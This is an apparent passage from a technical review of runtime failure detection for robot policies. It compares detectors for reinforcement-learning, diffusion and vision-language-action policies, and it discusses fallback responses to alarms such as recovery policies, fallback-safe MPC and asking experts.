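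The most promising approach to detecting changes inside the training range starts from a remark in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) that a physical robot is only one instance of the randomised parameters. Its motors may be at 90% of their nominal strength, but they don't jump between 50% and 150% from one run to the next. A detector that uses this robot's usual values as its baseline can pick up a change that would be unremarkable across the whole training range.

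### Inferred physics as an alarm signal

Some policies already receive a summary of the robot's physical parameters as an extra input. A network estimates this summary from recent states and actions. If the summary changes while the robot is running, something physical has probably changed.

In *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a real robotic crane. People operated the crane, so the results apply to the detector, not to a learned policy. In simulation, the researchers varied motor strength between 50% and 150% and trained one network to infer the physical parameters from the last 64 steps (about three seconds). Another network predicted the crane's next state from this estimate, the history and the operator's command.

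Each test began with ten normal runs to establish the usual parameter estimates and prediction errors for this crane. AWARE then scored later estimates and errors by their Mahalanobis distance from these reference values. It kept giving the prediction network the crane's original parameters. If it had supplied the latest estimate, the network could have correctly predicted the effects of a weak motor, and the error would have disappeared.

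Of the 240 runs, 80 were normal, 40 had a blow to the load or cable, and 120 had one motor slowed to 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of its normal speed. The table gives average precision, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct across all thresholds. Random scores reach 0.17.

| Method | Signals used | With motion capture | With cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator trained with a control policy | Parameters | 0.34 | 0.29 |
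| Transformer | Prediction error | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Best competing method | Both | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| AWARE | Both | 0.93 | 0.77 |

The parameter estimate was best at finding motors at 75% and 50%, which were within the training range. The prediction error was better for stronger faults and for collisions, which no parameter described. With cameras only, AWARE also identified the weak motor in 88% of cases, though its estimates took about four seconds to settle.

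The poor result in the first row suggests that simply reusing a policy's own estimate is risky. An estimator trained with a policy needs to retain only what helps the policy act, and the original version also compresses its summary, which Beddow and colleagues avoided. But part of the difference may arise because the original version has one signal instead of two. Beddow and colleagues expect false alarms if normal conditions change, such as when a mobile robot moves onto new terrain.

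### Thresholds from the simulator or from the robot

*RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) monitors a Unitree G1 humanoid 50 times a second. Its network learns from simulated runs to reconstruct the robot's readings and to predict how much each one normally varies. The detector raises an alarm if any single reading is extremely improbable or if the readings are extremely improbable on average. An optional check also raises an alarm when a reading leaves its normal range.

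The developer can set the thresholds using runs in the simulator or on the real robot. Thresholds from simulated runs show where the robot departs from its simulator, which is useful before deployment. While setting up the robot, Munn and colleagues found that its wrist motors were correcting their position too weakly, an error that had caused no obvious failure. With thresholds from the real robot, the detector flags only new changes, not the permanent gap between the robot and its simulator. But if the wrist settings had still been wrong during calibration, the detector would not have flagged them either.

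For the hardware tests, Munn and colleagues set the thresholds using three normal one-minute runs. With the range check, RAPT caught 56 of 63 anomalous runs, which included pushes, collisions, added loads, delays and motor failures. Three older detectors each caught 16 to 18. In 15 normal runs, RAPT raised one false alarm, during a deliberately difficult ten-minute run, while the other detectors each raised between two and nine.

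This is the strongest hardware result here for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, although it comes from a single robot over a short period. One false alarm in 15 runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 32%, so the trials can't confirm the 0.5% per episode that Munn and colleagues required in simulation. At that stricter rate, the detection rate in simulation fell to 72%, compared with 38% for the best older detector.

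## How are failures of diffusion and vision-language-action robot policies detected?

Many robots that fold towels or stack blocks run policies that learned mostly from human demonstrations rather than from reward. A diffusion policy turns random numbers into an action by removing noise in steps. Flow matching, a related technique, moves the random numbers towards an action along a learned path. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large pretrained model that turns camera images and a language instruction into robot actions. Many VLAs use flow matching to produce these actions.

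Two properties of these policies give a detector something new to measure. First, they start with random numbers, so the same image can lead to different actions. A detector can sample the policy repeatedly and measure how much the actions vary. Second, each output is an action chunk, a sequence of future actions, and the robot executes only the first few before the policy plans again from a new image. For example, if a chunk covers steps 0 to 15 and the robot replans after eight actions, the next chunk covers steps 8 to 23, and the detector can compare the two plans for steps 8 to 15.

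### Why novelty is no longer the target

A pretrained policy often succeeds in conditions that its demonstrations didn't include. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, on ten simulated tasks after changing the camera, lighting, background, image noise, object layout, instruction or the robot's starting pose. OpenVLA still succeeded in 751 of 1,400 runs. A perfect novelty detector would have raised an alarm in all 1,400 runs, so 54% of its alarms would have interrupted a run that was going to succeed.

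Detectors that look for unfamiliar images can raise false alarms when the policy succeeds. In a box-closing task described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, the policy succeeded in 41% of runs with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. Three detectors that compared image features with those from normal runs raised an alarm in all of these successful runs.

Policies also fail in familiar conditions. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* that an unlucky random sample can be enough to cause a failure.

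Most monitors for these policies are designed to predict whether the robot will complete its task. Experimenters label each run as a success or a failure and check whether the monitor raised at least one alarm. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs with an alarm and the share of successful runs without one, so guessing gives 0.5. A single false alarm at any step makes a whole successful run count as an error.

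### Comparing successive plans

A robot may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but it shouldn't keep changing its plan. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, turned this idea into a score called STAC, part of a monitor called Sentinel. Each time the policy replans, STAC samples a batch of chunks and compares it with the previous batch over the steps that both cover. It then adds up the differences:

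$$\eta_j = \sum_{i=1}^{j} \hat{D}\left(\bar{\pi}_{i-1},\, \tilde{\pi}_{i}\right)$$

Here $\bar{\pi}_{i-1}$ stands for the old plans for the shared steps, $\tilde{\pi}_i$ for the new ones, and $\hat{D}$ for a statistical distance between the two batches. Comparing batches matters because a single old plan might go left and a single new one right by chance. If half the plans in each batch go left and half go right, the distance is close to zero.

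The threshold is a high quantile, usually the 95th percentile, of the final totals from successful runs, as in the per-trajectory calibration described earlier. Agia and colleagues' hardware test used only ten such runs. Even if the threshold is set at the highest of the ten totals, an eleventh successful run will exceed it with probability 1/11, or about 9%, so ten runs can't guarantee a false-alarm rate of 5%.

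In its first tests, STAC was the only method with a balanced accuracy above 90% on PushT, a simulated pushing task with several valid strategies. In the box-closing task, it caught 99% of failures and raised no alarm in 94% of successful runs. On a real robot pushing a chair, STAC caught eight of ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

Comparing a running total with totals from complete runs can delay the alarm. Suppose a successful run adds 1 to the total at each step and lasts 80 to 120 steps, so the threshold is about 120. If a robot's plans start to disagree 50% more than normal at step 60, the total reaches 120 at step 100, when an average successful run would already be over. In simulation, Xu and colleagues found that STAC's alarms nearly always came later than the average successful run took to finish.

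They also left STAC out of their hardware tests because it took 1.45 seconds per step on their graphics card with 256 sampled plans. Agia and colleagues had described its computational overhead as negligible, so the overhead evidently depends on the policy and the hardware.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, propose a cheaper version, action chunk consistency (ACC), which needs only the chunks that the policy computes anyway. If a chunk has $H$ actions and the robot executes $R$ of them, successive chunks share $H-R$ steps. ACC averages the gap between the two plans over these steps and over $D$ coordinates, usually the three coordinates of the gripper's position:

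$$\hat{s}_t = \frac{1}{D\,(H-R)} \sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{1}{v_d} \sum_{i=1}^{H-R} \left| a^{\,t-1}_{R+i,\,d} - a^{\,t}_{i,\,d} \right|$$

The divisor $v_d$ is the distance between the lowest and highest planned position, with a minimum so that a nearly motionless robot doesn't get an enormous score. In one coordinate, an average gap of 1.5 cm scores 0.25 if the plan covers 6 cm and 3 if it covers 0.5 cm. Dividing by $v_d$ raises the score for slow, precise movements, where the same disagreement matters more.

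A single pair of chunks may differ only because the policy switched between two good options. ACC therefore smooths the score, keeping 90% of the old value at each update. ACC detected failures better than STAC on nearly all of the real tasks that Seligmann and colleagues tested.

### Scoring what the robot sees

A policy can misread a scene and still plan consistently, so agreement between its plans is weak evidence that it will succeed. Checking for unfamiliar observations can help detect these failures, because failure is more likely in an unfamiliar scene.

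FAIL-Detect, the framework by Xu and colleagues, accepts various scores and calibrates them on successful runs. Their own score, logpZO, uses a flow network that learns to turn observations from successful runs into Gaussian noise. The score is the squared length of the resulting vector $Z$:

$$s(O_t) = \lVert Z(O_t) \rVert^2$$

For example, if each observation were converted to just two numbers, a familiar one might become (0.5, −1.0) and score 1.25, while an unfamiliar one might become (3, −4) and score 25. Computing the score took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per step.

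The threshold varies with time because scores drift during a normal run. It is the average score of successful runs at step $t$ plus a margin, chosen so that at most a fixed fraction of successful runs ever cross it. Xu and colleagues report average balanced accuracies of about 76% in simulation and 74% on a two-armed robot, using the best-performing candidate score in each test. These figures are somewhat optimistic, since an engineer has to choose a score before seeing the results. But logpZO was among the top three in 11 of 16 accuracy comparisons in simulation, more often than any other score.

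The false-alarm limit holds only if conditions stay the same. On the real robot, Xu and colleagues started one task with a crumpled towel and another with a towel of a new colour. With thresholds set from ordinary runs, most scores did worse and sometimes flagged nearly every successful run. These alarms were partly reasonable, because the successful runs were often slow and jerky. Setting thresholds from successful runs in the new setting helped, but an operator can't collect those runs before the robot encounters it.

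The second half of VLA-FAIL applies the feature distance described earlier for reinforcement learning policies to a VLA's last hidden layer. The features contain a separate vector for each action in a chunk, so the detector computes one Mahalanobis distance per action and uses the largest. The means and covariances come from the demonstrations used to fine-tune the policy. The random numbers at the start of flow matching also affect the features, so the same image would give different distances. To prevent this, Seligmann and colleagues run the network an extra time, always with the same random numbers. On these features, neither random network distillation (RND) nor logpZO was better on average than the plain distance, although both require extra training.

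### One warning or two?

FIPER, the monitor from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, raises an alarm only if observations are unfamiliar and actions are uncertain. For observations, it uses RND on the policy's internal features. For actions, it samples $B$ chunks and adds up the entropy at each future step:

$$s_{\text{ACE}} = \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \hat{E}\left(a^{(1)}_{t+i}, \ldots, a^{(B)}_{t+i}\right)$$

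To estimate the entropy $\hat{E}$, FIPER sorts the sampled actions into bins. If half of them pass an obstacle 10 cm to the left and half 10 cm to the right, they fill two bins, with an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and a variance of 100 cm². If the policy instead spreads its samples evenly between these positions, straight through the obstacle, they might fill eight bins. The entropy then rises to $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$, but the variance falls to about 33 cm², so a detector based on variance would wrongly rate the second case as safer.

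FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a short window and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds. If each signal alone would interrupt at most 5% of successful runs, the combination can't interrupt more than 5%. VLA-FAIL and Sentinel raise an alarm when either of their signals does, so two signals that each interrupt 5% of successful runs could together interrupt up to 10%. But requiring both signals catches fewer failures. If two signals each catch 70% of failures independently, requiring both catches 49%, while accepting either catches 91%.

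Seligmann and colleagues compared several signals on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark with altered scenes, using two VLAs, X-VLA and the larger $\pi_{0.5}$. The table gives two metrics. The area under the precision–recall curve measures how well a score separates failed runs from successful ones. AUCPDT, their new metric, also accounts for delay. For each threshold, it averages the time of the first alarm in failed runs, as a fraction of the run, and counts a missed failure as 1. For example, alarms at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and one miss average 0.55. AUCPDT is the area under the curve of this average against precision, so lower is better.

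| Detector | X-VLA, precision–recall | X-VLA, AUCPDT | $\pi_{0.5}$, precision–recall | $\pi_{0.5}$, AUCPDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Action entropy from FIPER | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| ACC | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Feature distance | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| VLA-FAIL | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

STAC detects failures almost perfectly on one policy but is the worst method on the other. VLA-FAIL is more consistent and adds only 3 ms to X-VLA's 136 ms and 1 ms to $\pi_{0.5}$'s 77 ms. Action entropy is slightly better on $\pi_{0.5}$, but it requires sampling 32 chunks at every step, which is too slow for real-time control in this setup.

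Combining signals can also make detection worse. When $\pi_{0.5}$ performed a kitchen task on a real robot, the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.99 for ACC alone, 0.62 for the feature distance, and 0.74 for the combination. When either signal can trigger the alarm, false alarms from the weaker one reduce the combined detector's precision.

### Failing with confidence

A policy trained by imitation learns which actions tend to follow an image, but not how to check whether those actions are achieving the task. Suppose a robot is told to fetch the red mug but reaches for the blue one, because most demonstrations used a blue mug. Every sampled plan reaches for the same mug, successive plans agree, and the scene looks familiar. A robot that has stopped is an even clearer case, since two plans to stay still agree perfectly. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* tested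 STAC on consistent failures of this kind, and STAC caught only 44% of them. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can also miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

Sentinel covers these cases by running a vision-language model alongside STAC. The model receives a task description, the time limit and a video of the run so far, and classifies whether the robot is failing. Together, the model and STAC detected 93% of the consistent failures, and the false-positive rate rose by 7%. In the chair test, the vision-language model detected nine of ten failures without a false alarm, and the two methods together detected all ten. The video was essential, since GPT-4o classified every box-closing run as a failure when given only a single image.

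GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond in these 2024 tests. Agia and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because a stalled robot needs no urgent intervention. But a robot that is confidently doing damage, such as pouring water over a laptop, needs a faster monitor.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, look for the same information inside the policy. They label each step $t$ of a successful run of length $T$ with the remaining share of the run, $1 - t/T$, and fit a linear formula that predicts this share from the activations of $\pi_{0.5}$. The score is the gap between the predicted share $\hat{\zeta}$ and the share that should remain in a run of average length $\mu_T$:

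$$s_t = \hat{\zeta}(o_t) - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu_T}\right)$$

If successful runs take 100 steps on average, 30% of the task should remain at step 70. If the robot is stuck and the probe still reads 60% at that step, the score is 0.3 and grows with every further step. The probe needs no failed runs and almost no extra computation, and it is 5 to 20,000 times faster than monitors that use an external model. It should catch stalls and endless retries, but it may miss a robot that fetches the wrong mug on schedule. A monitor has to compare the scene with the instruction to detect that failure.

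The feature distance also detects some consistent failures. Seligmann and colleagues found that it tended to do better than ACC when the policy repeated an action endlessly or fell back on default movements that didn't fit the scene.

### Learning from failed runs

If a developer has recorded failed runs, they can train a classifier to detect failure. SAFE, a detector that Gu and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a small network trained on a VLA's internal features from both successful and failed runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) criticises how SAFE labels the data. Nobody marks when each run went wrong, so SAFE labels every step of a failed run as failure. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and misses the bowl only at step 80 of 100, about four-fifths of those labels are wrong.

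Their own method, Hide-and-Seek, uses the same features and the same outcome labels but doesn't assume that every step of a failed run is bad. It requires only that the highest score in a failed run exceed the highest score in a successful one by a margin $m$. For each pair of runs, training minimises

$$\max\left(0,\; m - \max_t s_t^{\text{fail}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\right)$$

With a margin of 0.5 and peaks of 0.6 and 0.4, the loss is 0.3. Training pushes the peaks apart until the gap reaches 0.5. This loss alone could produce an isolated spike, so a second term finds the sharpest rise in each failed run and pushes the average score after it above the average before it. Park and colleagues report a balanced accuracy up to 11.7% higher than the best earlier classifier's, with alarms close to where human annotators had marked the start of the failure.

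VLA-Scope uses simpler classifiers and adds information about the changed conditions. One classifier uses the first image and instruction to classify conditions as familiar or new, and another assigns new conditions to one of seven types of change. A third then estimates the risk of failure from the type of change, 14 statistics of the actions so far and a compressed average of the policy's internal features. After 60 actions, its AUROC on tasks excluded from training was 0.850, compared with 0.791 without the internal features. VLA-Scope also outperformed the simpler version of SAFE, retrained on the same runs.

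Zhu and colleagues tested the risk estimate on all changed runs, but in the complete system it runs only if the first classifier detects a change. That classifier missed 15% of changed runs, including 39% of those with a new object layout, so the complete system would do somewhat worse. They also trained on all seven types of change, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a type not seen in training.

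In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) try to raise an alarm before the robot acts. They first train a detector to compress camera images into a short representation and estimate the risk of failure from it. In failed runs, the target risk rises steadily from 0 at the first step to 1 at the last, which reduces the labelling problem. A second network uses this representation and the planned actions to predict the representation after those actions, and the same risk estimator is applied to the prediction. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk is too high.

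Adding the prediction lets the detector give different scores to two plans made from the same image, which a detector that uses only current observations cannot do. The improvement was modest on the LIBERO-10 benchmark, where a score combining accuracy and earliness rose from 0.671 to 0.701 for OpenVLA and from 0.750 to 0.780 for $\pi_0$, another VLA.

### What happens on a new task?

VLAs are supposed to follow instructions for many tasks, so a monitor that works only on the tasks it was fitted to is of limited use. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested several monitors on the same 600 runs of six simulated tasks. They fitted the monitors either on all six tasks or on only three, in which case they tested on the other three. The table shows AUROCs for separating failed from successful runs.

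| Monitor | Fitted on all tasks | Tested on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simpler network | 0.930 | 0.896 |
| SAFE, recurrent network | 0.923 | 0.859 |
| logpZO from FAIL-Detect | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| RND from FIPER | 0.874 | 0.661 |
| Action entropy from FIPER | 0.793 | 0.843 |
| STAC | 0.477 | 0.482 |

The two novelty scores lose most of their ability to detect failures on unseen tasks, presumably because everything about an unseen task is new, so novelty no longer distinguishes failure from success. Action entropy avoids this problem because it depends only on how much the policy's own samples vary. SAFE also transfers well, which suggests that failures on different tasks produce partly similar activations in the policy. But SAFE had the advantage of training on 300 failed runs as well as the 300 successful runs available to the other monitors.

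Bhardwaj and colleagues report that their progress probe has an overall AUROC of 0.788 in simulation and 0.78 on six real tasks, and describe it as competitive with SAFE. The simulation result is hard to reconcile with that claim, because both versions of SAFE score higher in the table, even on unseen tasks. The probe's clearer advantage is that it requires no examples of failure.

Park and colleagues saw a similar drop for novelty scores with OpenVLA on LIBERO-10. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.658 on seen tasks to 0.545 on unseen ones for logpZO, and from 0.670 to 0.513 for Mahalanobis distance, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

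The choice of monitor also depends on whether the developer can access the policy's activations and collect failed runs. A company that uses a VLA through a remote service may not have access to its activations, and failed runs are expensive to collect if the robot breaks things.

| Monitor | Needs failed runs | Samples the policy repeatedly | Needs internal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | No | Yes | No |
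| Sentinel's video check | No | No | No |
| FAIL-Detect with logpZO | No | No | Image features |
| FIPER | No | Yes | Yes |
| VLA-FAIL | No | No | Yes |
| Progress probes | No | No | Yes |
| SAFE, Hide-and-Seek, VLA-Scope | Yes | No | Yes |
| ReAP | Yes | No | No |

### How early is the warning?

An alarm is most useful before the robot fails. Liu and colleagues measured the average time of the first alarm in failed runs as a fraction of the run, counting missed failures as 1. For OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, the average was 0.33 for ReAP, 0.64 for the simpler version of SAFE and 0.81 for FIPER. But FIPER had the highest balanced accuracy, 0.81, compared with 0.77 for ReAP and 0.69 for SAFE. FIPER waits for two warnings before it raises an alarm, so we would expect its alarms to be later but more accurate.

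An early average alarm time can be misleading. For $\pi_0$, STAC's first alarm came at 0.24 on average, earlier than ReAP's at 0.40, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.58. Many of its alarms were probably false ones that happened to occur in runs that later failed. The metric counts these as early warnings because it doesn't record when the run went wrong. Seligmann and colleagues argue that the moment of failure is arbitrary when a robot can retry. That is a fair point, but without that moment we can't tell whether an early alarm anticipated the failure or preceded it by chance.

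Differences in run length can also inflate a detector's measured accuracy. Successful runs typically end when the task is complete, while failed ones continue until time runs out. Suppose successes take 80 to 120 steps and failures stop at 220. A detector that always raises an alarm at step 121 would have a balanced accuracy of 100%, although its alarm would come more than halfway through each failed run. Scores that accumulate over time, such as STAC's, can benefit from this effect, and so can the progress probe, whose formula includes elapsed time. Overdue tasks do deserve an alarm, but a timer can provide one, so a timer would be a sensible baseline. Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing all runs after 60 actions.

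Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the metrics have the same name. The area under the precision–recall curve depends on how often the policy fails, because random scoring gives an area equal to the share of failed runs. AUROC and balanced accuracy don't depend on the failure rate, but balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, and the choice of tasks affects both. Park and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both tested OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, where it succeeded in 51% and 54% of runs, respectively. Park and colleagues measured balanced accuracies of 0.66 for logpZO and 0.53 for RND on seen tasks. Liu and colleagues measured 0.53 for logpZO and 0.72 for RND, which reverses the ranking.

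## What should an agent do when a detector raises an alarm?

An alarm makes a robot safer only if it leads to a useful response. The table lists six possible responses and the main condition for each to work.

| Response | Works only if |
|---|---|
| Stop | Standing still is safe |
| Hand over to a simpler controller | That controller doesn't depend on the part that failed |
| Follow a recovery policy | Its training covered similar dangers |
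| Replan cautiously | At least one available plan is safe |
| Gather information | There is time and room for a harmless test |
| Ask a person or a stronger policy | The answer comes in time and improves on the agent's own choice |

A warehouse robot can usually stop, but the lander cannot stop in mid-air. Another response is to gather information, as a pilot does when yawing an aircraft to check for a dead engine.

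### When is an alarm worth acting on?

Let $p$ be the probability that a real fault caused the alarm. If it did, the expected harm is $H_\pi$ if the policy stays in control and $H_f$ if the fallback takes over. Intervening also has a cost $C$, such as lost time, whether or not the fault is real. The agent should intervene when the expected harm avoided exceeds that cost:

$$p\,(H_\pi - H_f) > C$$

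The probability $p$ that an alarm is real is often much lower than the detector's accuracy. Suppose one episode in 1,000 is anomalous, and the detector raises an alarm in 95% of anomalous episodes and 5% of normal ones. In 100,000 episodes, it catches 95 of the 100 anomalies but also raises 4,995 false alarms, so only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 2%, are real.

It can still be right to act on every alarm. Suppose a crash costs 100,000, the fallback reduces the expected cost of a real fault to 10,000, and an intervention costs 500. Intervening is worthwhile whenever $p$, the probability that an alarm signals a real fault, exceeds 500/90,000, or about 0.6%. If an intervention costs 2,000, the threshold rises to about 2.2%, and alarms with $p$ between the two thresholds are no longer worth acting on. When faults are rare, reducing the cost of intervention can therefore matter as much as improving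 the detector.

### Is there enough time?

The fallback also has to finish its work before the harm occurs:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{fallback}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

Each of the four times is either counted from the onset of the fault or is the length of a stage after it. Suppose a faulty engine would crash the lander 60 steps after onset. If the alarm comes after 24 steps and a recovery controller needs 30 steps to level the craft, six steps remain for deciding what to do. A detector that takes 40 steps is too slow for this fallback, however accurate it is. Lowering the threshold would trigger the alarm sooner but also add false alarms, which would reduce $p$.

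Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, provide evidence of how often time runs out. Their agent has a task policy, which pursues the reward, and a recovery policy, which only tries to avoid violations such as hitting a wall. A further network, the safety critic, estimates the risk of a violation after a proposed action. If $c_t$ is 1 when step $t$ violates a constraint and 0 otherwise, the critic learns

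$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right]$$

The discount $\gamma$ gives less weight to violations further in the future. If the risk of the task policy's action exceeds a threshold, the agent takes the recovery policy's action instead.

This trigger responds to predicted harm rather than novelty, so a harmless change won't necessarily set it off. But the critic first learns from recorded violations, so it may miss kinds of harm absent from the recordings. In a task where a gripper had to lift one block without toppling others, the initial recordings contained 20,000 transitions, 363 of them with violations, but the method still worked well with only 1,000 transitions.

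Thananjeyan and colleagues compared methods by the number of successes per violation during training. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method's in six simulated tasks, and about three times as high on a surgical robot arm that had to avoid obstacles.

They also recorded whether the recovery policy was already active when a violation occurred. In the block-lifting task, it was active in 95% to 98% of violations, depending on the type of recovery policy. In a maze, the figures were 83% and 86%. In these cases, the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy could not avert it, perhaps sometimes because the warning came too late. On the real robot, the recovery policy was inactive in all the violations because the critic had not detected the danger.

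Thananjeyan and colleagues find the simulated results encouraging, because the agent could ask a person for help when the recovery policy is weak. Their settings suggest that the person would have very little time to respond. In the maze, $\gamma$ was 0.5 and the threshold was 0.15. A crash that is certain to happen in three steps has a risk of $0.5^3 = 0.125$, which is below the threshold, so an accurate critic would trigger recovery only two steps before the crash. In the block-lifting task, the settings for the better recovery policy allow six steps. A larger $\gamma$ gives earlier warnings, but in their tests very large values made it hard to distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

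### Keeping an escape route open

Stopping can create a new danger. A drone that loses its camera over a busy road should not land immediately, and when the alarm comes it may already be unable to reach a safe landing place. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) therefore plan the fallback before anything goes wrong.

Their method builds on model predictive control (MPC), which plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. At every step, the controller computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that start with the same action, so if the alarm comes at the next step, it can still follow the rest of the fallback plan. The fallback plan must end in a recovery set, a group of states in which the system can remain safe without the neural network that interprets its camera images. For a drone, these might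 be all the states in which it has landed away from the road.

In a simulated road crossing, the drone slowed near the road and stayed within reach of a landing place on the near side until it found a plan that could reach the far side. Another controller looked for a fallback only after the camera failed, and it crash-landed on the road. In a second simulation, the camera failed while the drone was landing, and the safe response was to climb away. Because the same fault called for landing in one case and climbing in the other, a single emergency routine would have been wrong in one of them.

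The plans are safe only if the alarm comes no later than the first step at which the camera-based estimates become too inaccurate. Sinha and colleagues set the alarm threshold using runs in which this happened. From each run, they take only the anomaly score at that first step, which avoids the problem of correlated steps within an episode. With $n$ such runs, they set the threshold so that the probability of missing a fault is at most

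$$\delta + \frac{1}{n+1}$$

With 49 faults and $\delta = 0.08$, for example, the limit is 10%. With 19 faults or fewer, guaranteeing a miss rate of 5% would require a constant alarm. This guarantee uses scores from actual faults, so unlike the detection guarantee by Prashant and colleagues, it doesn't assume that faults raise the score. With a poor detector, the guarantee would still hold, but there would be more false alarms.

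They tested the complete system on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. Its network had learned to estimate position from 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, and rain or snow could degrade its estimates. The fallback was to brake. They used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing. With the miss rate limited to 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs that ended in braking, it would have left the runway had it not braked. False alarms were close to zero even when the miss rate was limited to 5%.

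The guarantee holds only if the mix of weather is the same in calibration and use, so it doesn't cover a kind of failure that nobody has recorded. It also requires the controller to have a correct model of the aircraft's dynamics, apart from disturbances of limited size. Worn brakes, the kind of change that many of the detectors in earlier sections try to find, could make the planned fallback fail.

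### Buying time for a slower decision

Many alarms come from harmless oddities, and deciding whether an oddity matters can take longer than detecting it. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) extends the same approach with AESOP, a system that combines a fast detector with a slow language model.

The detector converts a description of the scene into a vector and compares it with vectors from normal operation. If nothing similar is on record, it raises an alarm and sends the description to the language model, which chooses whether to continue or switch to one of several fallbacks. Meanwhile, the controller keeps all of those fallbacks available by requiring their plans to share the same actions for as long as the language model may need to answer. In practice, the drone usually slows down.

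In 500 simulated scenarios, AESOP always reached the landing area that the language model chose. The 2023 controller, which does not account for the language model's delay, reached it in 23% of cases, and a controller that planned its escape only after detecting danger reached it in 15%. Since the scenarios involved the same kinds of flight, the difference shows how much the decision time in the timing condition can matter.

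The simulation assumed that an answer takes at most 1.5 seconds. On the real drone, the detector and the image processing took about 0.05 seconds, but with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. A drone flying at the simulation's average speed of 2.5 metres per second would travel 47 metres in 18.9 seconds. These response times are from 2024 and current models may be faster, but the controller still needs a reliable upper limit on the delay. Sinha and colleagues don't specify what the drone should do if the answer doesn't arrive in time.

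The mathematical guarantee covers reaching the chosen area but doesn't ensure that the choice is a good one. In a test with written descriptions of flights, GPT-4 triggered a fallback for 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. If it sorted the alarms in the base-rate example equally well, 85 real alarms and 500 false ones would remain, raising the share of real alarms from 2% to about 14%, but the system would miss ten more faults. Because the first response is only to slow down, a false alarm does little harm while the language model is working.

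In the hardware demonstration, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered such a false alarm. The language model classified the keyboard as harmless, and the drone landed as planned. The drone diverted to a second landing site when another drone occupied the first, and it hovered in a holding area when both were occupied.

### Planning cautiously

A planner can also become more cautious without a separate alarm. Robust imitative planning, which Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) propose in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, uses an ensemble of models trained on recordings of expert drivers. Each model $q_k$ estimates how likely an expert would be to drive a path $y$ in scene $x$. Leaving aside the term for reaching the destination, the cautious version chooses

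$$\arg\max_y \; \min_k \; \log q_k(y \mid x)$$

It scores each path by the lowest log-likelihood that any of the models assigns to it. Suppose three models give swerving left log-likelihoods of −1, −1 and −9, and give braking −4 each. Swerving has the higher average (−3.7 against −4), but the rule picks braking because its lowest score is −4, compared with −9 for swerving. In a familiar scene, the models mostly agree, so the rule has little effect on which path is chosen.

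On recorded traffic from Boston, the worst-case rule chose paths about 10% closer to those of the human drivers than a single model did. Averaging the models gave most of this improvement. The test only compared paths with recordings, so the car's decisions never affected what it saw next. On a simulated benchmark of unfamiliar driving scenes, Filos and colleagues also report better results than all the methods they compared against, though they claim recovery from only some of the changes.

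The worst-case rule fails if every model makes the same mistake, as the ensembles in earlier sections often did. It can also be too cautious, because one badly fitted model can make it reject every sensible path. An extended version asks an expert driver when the models' ratings of the chosen plan vary too much, and learns from the answer.

### When is an expert worth asking?

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) study this decision when the agent can't practise with the expert during training. At test time, the agent has to cope with an altered environment and an unfamiliar expert at once. Their benchmark, YRC-Bench, provides simulated experts in a range of environments, and the agent has to learn when to act alone and when to yield control, with a penalty for each request.

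To decide whether to ask an expert for help, an agent needs to consider how much better the expert would do, as well as how novel the state is. Suppose that asking deducts 5 points and that the agent expects to earn 120 more points by itself in an unfamiliar state. It should ask an expert who would earn 200, but not one who would earn 122, even though the state is equally new to the agent in both cases. The expert may even do worse than the agent if the situation is new to both of them. An agent that has never worked with the expert has to estimate the difference between their scores indirectly, for example from its own uncertainty.

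### Act, think or abstain

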